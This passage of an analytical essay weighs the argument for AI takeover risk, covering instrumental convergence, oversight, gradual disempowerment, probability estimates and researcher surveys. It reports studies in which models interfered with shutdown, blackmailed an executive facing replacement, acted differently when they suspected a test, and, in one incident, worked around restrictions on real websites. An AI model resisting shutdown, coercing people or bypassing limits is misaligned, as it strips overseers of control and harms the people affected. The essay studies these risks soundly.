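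The prediction becomes firmer as the available power grows. In Tarsney's model, absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good for every agent as any other position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would lose too much by trying to get it. But if future machines live among many rivals, as powerful people do today, then seeking power will be risky and will rule out other things they might want. In that case, Tarsney says, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what they will do. His result therefore makes step 7 depend partly on step 8, the claim that machines would succeed.

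Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. So the argument for step 7 also needs step 6, the claim that some machines' goals will conflict with what people want.

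### Tests of shutdown and blackmail

Researchers can test for an incentive by watching what systems do. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of simple tasks on a computer and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to keep working, even when instructed not to. In the most extreme case, a model interfered in 97 per cent of runs.

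This looks like Omohundro's chess robot, but the rates of resistance varied greatly with the wording of the instructions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They suspected that the instructions left the models unclear about whether finishing the tasks or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade's later tests still found some resistance under clear instructions, so confusion may not explain all of it. A model that ignores a shutdown because it misreads its instructions is different from one that understands them but values staying on more than following them.

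Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would harm people to protect themselves or their goals. It put sixteen models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and had an embarrassing secret. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. Some models also misbehaved when they faced replacement but their goals did not conflict with the firm's, which is closer to what instrumental convergence predicts.

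The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96 per cent rate therefore applies to one contrived situation and can't be used to estimate how often models blackmail people. The result does show that the models' training hadn't ruled out blackmail, which matters to anyone deciding whether to put a model in charge of real email.

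*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism. It compares studies of scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Some of the ape researchers were fond of their animals and hoped for a striking result, and they relied on anecdotes and read too much into the apes' signs. The paper describes similar faults in work on AI, including a lack of proper control conditions and a readiness to describe models in human terms. The comparison applies better to striking single transcripts than to experiments that vary one instruction at a time and count the results.

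Models also often suspect that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse if it treats an obviously staged scene as a story and plays the villain. In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of runs in which it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This suggests that tests may understate bad behaviour, although what a model writes about its situation doesn't always reflect what drives its choices.

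Incidents outside staged scenarios avoid some of these problems. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

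A system trained to finish its tasks can be expected to work around restrictions, which makes it harder to control, but this is a narrow kind of power-seeking. A clerk who borrows a colleague's password to meet a deadline has broken a rule and gained some access, but that doesn't suggest the clerk wants to run the company. Nor does blocking a shutdown to finish some sums suggest that a model seeks power more broadly. Both the tests and the incidents support a weak form of Thorstad's second claim, that some systems will pursue a little power when it helps with the task in front of them. They don't show a system giving up its task to gather power for later use, or seeking more power than the task required. Such behaviour would be much better evidence for his third claim, though a system capable of it might also have reason to hide it.

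## Whether people would lose control

A machine that seeks power may fail to get it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, separate the question of whether AI systems would seek power from the question of whether they would get it. Step 8 is the claim that machines that seek power would succeed, and that people could never undo this. The usual argument for it starts from intelligence. Four of the podcast guests whose reasoning Koçak and colleagues studied argued that a vastly more intelligent being can model, predict and exploit a less intelligent one, so people couldn't control such an AI or bargain with it.

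Whether greater intelligence would be enough for an AI to take control from people depends on what each side starts with and what it can do. These are empirical questions, which the meaning of "intelligent" doesn't settle. In chess, for example, even a perfect player with only a king will lose to a competent opponent who has a king and a queen.

### What power depends on besides intelligence

People start with control of nearly everything, including the data centres, power stations, banks and armies. An AI running on one company's computers could earn or steal money and pay people to do what it can't do itself, but each payment would give somebody a chance to notice.

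According to *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, not because he is exceptionally good at planning. On this view, a brilliant machine that nobody trusted would have little power. Authority is also harder to steal than money. But people may give authority to machines that do good work, and a machine could also act through somebody who already has authority.

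Whether people could respond to an AI takeover depends on how fast it happens. A system that could do everything it needed through software might take over in an afternoon, before any government had begun to respond. If it had to build factories first, people would have months or years to notice. Takeover therefore becomes easier as computers run more of the world's weapons, factories and payments, even if AI doesn't get smarter.

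If many companies own equally capable AI systems with different aims, any system that moves against people may have to fight the others. But rivalry can also help a conqueror. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers and defeated the Aztec Empire two years later, largely because tens of thousands of the empire's local enemies fought beside him and smallpox killed many of its defenders. The Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the Aztecs. An AI system might likewise find allies among people who are already fighting one another.

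### Humans and other apes

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do, as Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence*. People endangered gorillas because they wanted timber and farmland in places where gorillas lived, not out of hatred.

The comparison between humans and gorillas shows that a more intelligent species can gain control over a less intelligent one without planning to. But it is a single case, and intelligence explains only part of it. People with brains like ours existed for well over a hundred thousand years while posing little danger to gorillas. They became far more powerful than gorillas after they accumulated tools and knowledge, grew numerous and learned to cooperate in large groups, even though the gap in intelligence stayed much the same. An AI system might gain power faster, because it learns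 from what people have written and its owners can copy it quickly.

Gorillas also didn't design people. They couldn't shape what people wanted, inspect human brains for signs of trouble, or switch people off. AI companies can do all of these things to AI systems to some extent, though how much this helps depends on how well their methods work.

Failing to eliminate a species is also different from failing to control it. People are far more intelligent than rats and have never managed to rid London of them, but people still control the city.

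### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They begin with an argument that has two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject either the premise that AI will become extremely powerful or the premise that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways of rejecting each. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems appear, their goals might give them no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that aim to.

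They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. This leaves out a world where AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their private lives, which would be a takeover, and includes terrorists using AI to destroy humanity, which is misuse, so their estimates are not estimates of takeover. The estimates also cover the next few thousand years, which gives each safeguard much longer to fail.

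Someone who relies on scientific barriers denies step 3 (people can and will build machines that match human intelligence) or step 4 (machines will go far beyond it). Denying only step 4 may not be enough, because large numbers of human-level systems might be dangerous too. Some critics expect progress to stall because developers will run out of human writing to train on, or because larger language models won't learn to plan. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may matter for decades but are less relevant over millennia. The objection about planning already looks weak, because models now complete long tasks in METR's tests.

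A ban would also make step 3 or step 4 false, depending on how much it prohibited. Governments could allow existing systems and forbid anything more capable, though the line between the two would be blurry. They could go further and forbid machine learning, or even programming languages. Monitoring the specialized chips that large models need would help, because these are scarce and very hard to make.

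Cappelen and colleagues see three main obstacles to a ban. Governments don't agree that AI threatens humanity, governments and AI companies have a lot to gain from it, and anyone who stops leaves rivals free to continue. To illustrate the first, they quote Amodei saying in a 2024 interview that "Right now, we don't have an emergency". He has since called for the industry to slow down, so disagreement may be less of an obstacle now, but the competition remains.

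Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could lead to a ban. A small accident is fairly likely but probably wouldn't persuade anyone. One that killed half of humanity would surely persuade the survivors but is much less likely. The accident would also have to be clearly caused by AI, and the problem behind it hard to fix. Past accidents have had mixed effects. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and are still getting bigger.

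Preventing a small AI disaster could make a larger one more likely. Suppose a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, research continues, and in 2040 a more capable AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. If the city had been lost, governments might have banned the research in time. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues stress that they don't recommend causing accidents. They want people to be ready to press for a ban if an accident happens.

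Relying on harmless goals means denying step 6 (some machines' goals will conflict with what people want) or step 7 (they will seek power over people). Someone who denies step 5 can also rely on harmless goals, because the term covers machines with no long-term goals. Machines could be harmless without being good, for example if they cared only about obscure mathematics or left to explore space.

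Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Companies will train AI workers to help them defeat other companies, so the machines will take sides in human conflicts. Machines may also compete with people for resources and resist control, as instrumental convergence suggests. Finally, companies wouldn't be satisfied with indifferent machines. If a company's best system flew off into space without hurting anyone, its engineers would try to build one that stayed. The last point is a good one about what companies want, but a machine can be useful to them without being dangerous.

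Cappelen and colleagues find the comparison with rival countries only somewhat reassuring. Countries hold back partly because they fear the damage their rivals could do, but deterrence works only between powers of roughly similar strength. People might be no more able to deter a superintelligence than gorillas are to deter a logging company. Cappelen and colleagues add that a machine would have more reason to fight if people kept frustrating its goals and replacing it with newer models. They therefore suggest that treating AI systems well might make people safer.

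Someone who relies on oversight accepts all the earlier steps and denies step 8. But every safeguard can fail, including human supervisors, lie detectors for AI and off switches, and small risks add up over thousands of years. If the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand years is about 63 per cent. To keep the total below 5 per cent over three thousand years, the yearly risk would have to stay below about one in 58,000.

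The total risk depends heavily on whether the yearly risk falls. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, the total never exceeds about 18 per cent. AI systems might help reduce the yearly risk by improving safety methods. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fall behind from time to time, because each new ability brings dangers that older methods weren't designed for. They also expect developers to respond to safer systems by building more powerful ones. Both expectations are plausible, but they leave open how often safety would fall behind and how dangerous those periods would be.

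### From four safeguards to a probability

To estimate the probability of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that the safeguards fail. If the four safeguards have probabilities *t*, *b*, *g* and *o* of working, each given that the earlier ones have failed, then

P(destruction) = (1 − t)(1 − b)(1 − g)(1 − o).

They illustrate this with five imaginary people:

| Person | Technical barriers | Ban | Harmless goals | Oversight | Destruction |
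|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in harmless goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues describe difficulties that, in their view, make the strong optimist's figures unreasonable. They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, for example at least 5 per cent. Suppose you think technical barriers or a ban have at most an 80 per cent chance of stopping extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk below 5 per cent, you would need to be at least 75 per cent confident that harmless goals or oversight would save people if such AI appeared.

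The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are guesses, and small changes to them affect the result. In his commentary on Cappelen and colleagues, Dung points out that they may have overlooked some ways to survive. Perhaps there will be so many rival AI systems that none can take control, just as no single person has ever been able to destroy humanity. If this counts as a fifth safeguard and has a 50 per cent chance of working, the moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25 per cent to about 3.1 per cent.

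Dung concludes that listing ways to survive gives an upper limit on the risk. Arguments like Carlsmith's, which list what must happen for a disaster, give a lower limit because they may leave out other routes to disaster. He recommends using both methods.

Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons not to come, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. People rarely miss parties for reasons nobody thought of. But we know this from experience with parties, which we don't have with superintelligence.

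They are willing to add rivalry between AI systems as a fifth survival story, though they doubt it would necessarily make people safer. Suppose half of all superintelligent systems are aligned and half aren't. If the two groups bargain peacefully, the aligned systems might secure about half of the world's resources for people. But the groups might fight instead, and the aligned systems might lose if making them safe also made them less capable.

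A person who knows nothing about the safeguards might also underestimate the risk. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that because of how the safeguards are related, such a person should think destruction more probable than it may at first seem. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose you believe that all four safeguards are equally reliable, but every level of reliability from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally probable to you. The first has a 1/2 chance of failing. If it does fail, that suggests they are all unreliable, so the chance that the second fails rises to 2/3. By the same reasoning, the chances for the third and fourth are 3/4 and 4/5. The chance that all four fail is

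1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5,

or 20 per cent, which is more than three times the moderate optimist's figure.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this debate starts from the wrong picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In their sense, a "normal" technology can be as important as electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

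*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, argues that a new AI ability has little effect until a company turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. For example, almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

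Narayanan and Kapoor mainly reject step 8. They say that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They partly reject step 4 too, predicting that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, it will be harder for an AI to gain power by persuading people.

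They favour resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected problems, over drastic restrictions. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they warn that restrictions designed for superintelligence would make matters "much worse" if AI turns out to be normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account is most convincing about takeovers that require many organisations to hand over control, because organisations change slowly. It is less convincing about what happens inside AI companies, which can use a new system for their own research without waiting for hospitals or airports to adopt it. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is already happening. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and they acknowledged in a note that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. Nobody has shown that it has happened, but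 "nowhere close" is now hard to defend. They could still say that laws and customers would limit what a self-improving system could do, but this is true only as long as people enforce the laws and customers can refuse to use the system.

Slow adoption doesn't guarantee that people will stay in control. Electricity took decades to spread, yet no modern country could now give it up. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will be gradual to the claim that AI resembles earlier technologies. Even if AI spreads as gradually as electricity did, it could make decisions for its users, which electric lights never do.

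### Losing control gradually

According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. They would still sign the orders and could refuse the advice. But like the doctors in Dennett's example, they would face consequences for overruling a machine that was usually right, in their case losing business to competitors. The company's rules might still put a person in charge even though the machine was making the decisions in practice.

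*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. The "decisive" hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligence seizing power. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

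Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. For instance, citizens resist increased surveillance, and governments respond with still more. A society in this state might not survive a shock that a healthier one could absorb.

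The scenario shows how a collapse could happen, but not that it is likely. Societies have recovered from world wars and depressions, and problems often lead to repairs as well as further problems. A collapse also wouldn't necessarily be a takeover, because it could leave neither people nor machines in control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over governments, companies and cultures without any machine trying to take it. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if machines did the work and taxes on AI profits funded the state. Companies and cultures would also depend less on people.

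This is a passive loss of control, which Bales would not call takeover. But humanity could lose its say over the future just as completely. The table compares what each route requires:

| Step | Seizure of power | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: people build machines that match human intelligence | Yes | Yes, at least for most jobs | No |
| 4: machines go far beyond human level | In most versions | No | No |
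| 5: machines pursue goals over long plans | Yes | No | No |
| 6: machines' goals conflict with what people want | Yes | No | No |
| 7: machines seek power over people | Yes | No | No |
| 8: the loss is permanent | Yes | Yes | Yes, because society can't recover |

Someone who rejects the premise of superintelligence, or who agrees with Pinker that machines won't want to dominate anyone, therefore still has to consider gradual disempowerment. That argument replaces steps 4 to 7 with the political claim that people keep their influence mainly because others need their work, and that they won't pass laws to protect that influence in time. The evidence for this claim is mixed. Many governments that depend on oil revenue are undemocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Retired people have a great deal of political influence in most democracies although few of them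 work, perhaps because they vote and younger people expect to retire one day.

It is also unclear who would end up in control. If a few owners of AI companies could still tell their AI systems what to do, most people would have lost power to other people, not to AI. For humanity as a whole to lose control, even the owners would have to be unable to change course, perhaps because any company or country that did so would quickly fall behind.

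A gradual loss of control would be harder to prevent in one respect, because there might never be an obvious moment to act. Kate Vredenburgh, another critic of Cappelen and colleagues, points out that a rule against policies with a serious chance of great harm might never apply, since no single year of AI development would seem dangerous enough. They reply that each year of development also makes the next harder to stop, and that a careful decision-maker would count this as part of the harm. They agree that real governments would find such a rule difficult to follow, especially when other countries kept developing AI.

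## How probable and how bad a risk must be to deserve serious attention

Few people are certain about all eight steps. Someone who finds each step plausible but uncertain has to combine those doubts into one probability, then decide whether it is high enough to matter.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the best-known attempt at the arithmetic. He estimated the chance that six claims would all turn out true by 2070:

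1. People will be able to build, at a price they can afford, AI systems that are highly capable, carry out plans and understand how power over people would help with those plans.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
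5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave these claims probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all six are true is therefore

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent. Without the last claim, which is about how bad the outcome would be, the chance of permanent disempowerment is about 5.4 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

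He warned readers not to rely too heavily on the numbers. His original estimate varied between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high figures for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of an imaginary sceptic and an imaginary pessimist. The last two columns show what his total would be if he adopted the sceptic's or the pessimist's figure for the premise in that row alone.

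| Premise | Carlsmith | Sceptic | Pessimist | Total with sceptic's figure | Total with pessimist's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible | 65% | 50% | 95% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 60% | 95% | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 10% | 80% | 1.3% | 10.3% |
| Some seek power and do great damage | 65% | 30% | 90% | 2.4% | 7.1% |
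| They disempower humanity | 40% | 5% | 80% | 0.6% | 10.3% |
| This is a catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 98% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.04% | 51% | | |

The sceptic's and the pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of about 1,400, although neither is certain about any premise. Most of the gap comes from two premises, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones and that power-seeking would end in the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith's own probabilities for these premises also have the most room to rise, since each is 40 per cent and could be multiplied by two and a half before reaching certainty.

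Physicalism and computationalism bear mainly on whether such systems are feasible. If Carlsmith became certain that the systems are feasible, his overall risk estimate would rise only from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent.

His reasons for the two 40 per cent estimates have little to do with the nature of the mind. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many faults before anyone used a system, and thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the damage done by Hurricane Katrina, far short of humans losing control of the world.

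### Whether long chains mislead

Some people think multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises makes the risk look too small. Carlsmith himself mentions that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent can't get above 53 per cent with six premises, or 12 per cent with twenty. Splitting the same argument into more premises would then lower the estimate without any new evidence. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy".

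When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier ones are true. If a city cancels its trains, buses and flights on 2 per cent of winter days each, multiplying the three figures suggests that all of them stop on only eight days in a million. But if the trains have stopped, it is probably snowing hard, so the buses and flights have probably stopped too. Similarly, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, then safety methods have failed badly and governments have been slow to react. Anyone estimating the chance that disempowerment follows has to picture that world rather than the present one.

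To check for these biases, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. The result was again about 5 per cent. He admits this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

The opposite complaint is that the probability given to each step is too high, because a single premise can contain several others. To disempower humanity, for instance, AI systems might have to avoid detection, gather resources, defeat rival systems and stop people from ever recovering. If each of these has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of all four is 41 per cent, close to Carlsmith's figure. If each has a 60 per cent chance, the chance of all four is 13 per cent.

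Carlsmith also had two general doubts about his own estimate. The scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about AI, which he expected to distort his judgement in ways that were hard to correct.

Both complaints are reasonable, and no formula shows which bias is larger. A person can at least estimate the total probability directly, estimate it again through a chain, and ask what explains any difference. If the direct estimate is 30 per cent and the chain gives 1 per cent, at least one must be wrong.

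### One chain or several routes

Like Dung, Carlsmith treats the result of such a chain as a lower limit, because it leaves out other routes to catastrophe. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith thinks such cases would add only a percentage point or two, but his estimate covers only catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power. It leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because nobody needs their work.

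If several routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …,

where each p is the probability of one route. Three independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a total of 14.3 per cent. But routes to AI takeover are unlikely to be independent. All of them require people to build capable machines, and a government able to block one might block the others. If the three disasters could happen only together, the total would be 5 per cent. If no two could happen together, it would be 15 per cent.

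A critic who finds a weak step in one route to AI takeover lowers the total probability by at most that route's share. But someone who adds routes has to give reasons for believing in each one. A long list of routes is a weak argument if each has a negligible chance of happening.

### What AI researchers believe

The inputs are guesses, so it helps to know what informed people guess. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It included a question on the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.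 The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Of those who were pessimistic overall, 59 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good outcomes. The extinction question doesn't mention AI systems seizing power, so the answers may include wars and engineered diseases caused by people.

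Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gathers the main criticisms of the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some told respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines better than humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Others were suspicious because AI Impacts had received money from funders who campaign about existential risk.

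Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers several such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that the survey would cover extinction. About 15 per cent of those invited took part, and 95 per cent of those who answered any questions reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent.

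That last finding is good evidence that the result didn't come from worried researchers volunteering in large numbers. But it supports another of Dietterich's complaints, that few respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. If people who have hardly thought about a subject give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

More recent surveys suggest that concern has grown. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers by Grace's group, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on another survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

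People who work on these risks give higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent, with individual answers from 5 to 95 per cent. The question wasn't limited to AI, and some respondents said they wouldn't count a future in which human values still had a major influence as either outcome.

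Selection explains much of the difference. People seldom make a career of preventing a disaster that they consider negligible, and the organisers invited people who already worked on such disasters. Audiences can also select themselves. When researchers put a similar question to people who came to a public event at Harvard about AI and existential risk, the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. This doesn't show that worried people are wrong, since people who specialise in a danger may have good reason to worry about it more than others do. But we can't treat the summit's 25 per cent as the view of experts in general.

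A person can also think the future risk is high while having little concern about present systems. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, gave that estimate for the next ten years but described current risks as low.

### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. Of the 111 who replied, about two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers.

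Respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. The other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop drives to preserve itself. Of the eight steps, the two groups disagreed mainly about whether machines will have goals (step 5), seek power (step 7) and succeed (step 8). None of the nine statements Field asked them to rate was about whether the mind is physical.

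The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the arguments. Sixty-three per cent of the whole sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field infers that people need a clearer grounding in these concepts. That may be right, but low concern could also cause the unfamiliarity, since someone who thinks a risk is imaginary has little reason to read about it. The comparison between groups is rough because the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

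Even so, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent thought that people overstate those risks. These views are consistent, because someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2 per cent can find an estimate of 25 per cent alarmist and still want researchers to work on the problem.

These surveys are weak evidence about the size of the risk. AI researchers know how engineers train systems, but Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment depends at least as much on armies, markets and governments. The surveys are much better evidence against the claim that nobody who understands AI is worried.

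### Concern for people alive today

Whether a 5 per cent risk is a lot depends on what one stands to lose. Many writers on existential risk are longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is one of the most important things people can do. They count the loss of everyone who might have lived over millions of years. Worry about AI doesn't depend on this view, though critics sometimes assume it does.

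In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, even if it counts only people who are already alive. Governments already use this kind of analysis for roads and medicines.

One method values lives by what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use figures of roughly that size or higher. At $10 million each, the lives of the United States' 340 million or so people are worth about $3,400 trillion. Spending 1 per cent of the country's annual output, about $300 billion, would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about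 0.009 percentage points, or one in 11,000. For someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent, removing a hundredth of it would be more than enough to justify the spending.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones similarly finds that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year could be justified, even after allowing for doubt about how much the spending would achieve and giving no weight to future generations. He points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

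These calculations have limits. The $10 million figure comes from small risks, and for a 10 per cent risk it implies that each person would pay $1 million, which most people don't have. Nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy. The calculations also concern death, and people might survive a takeover. If someone thinks that half of all takeovers would kill everyone and the rest would be a fifth as bad, then a 5 per cent chance of takeover is as bad as a 3 per cent chance of death.

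Concern for people alive today can also count against slowing AI down. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent nearly all of those deaths, each year of delay could result in almost that many more, which is as bad as a 0.7 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive. A year's delay would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Safety research that doesn't delay AI wouldn't have to meet that standard. So two people who take the risk equally seriously may support different policies.

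### When a probability is too small to matter

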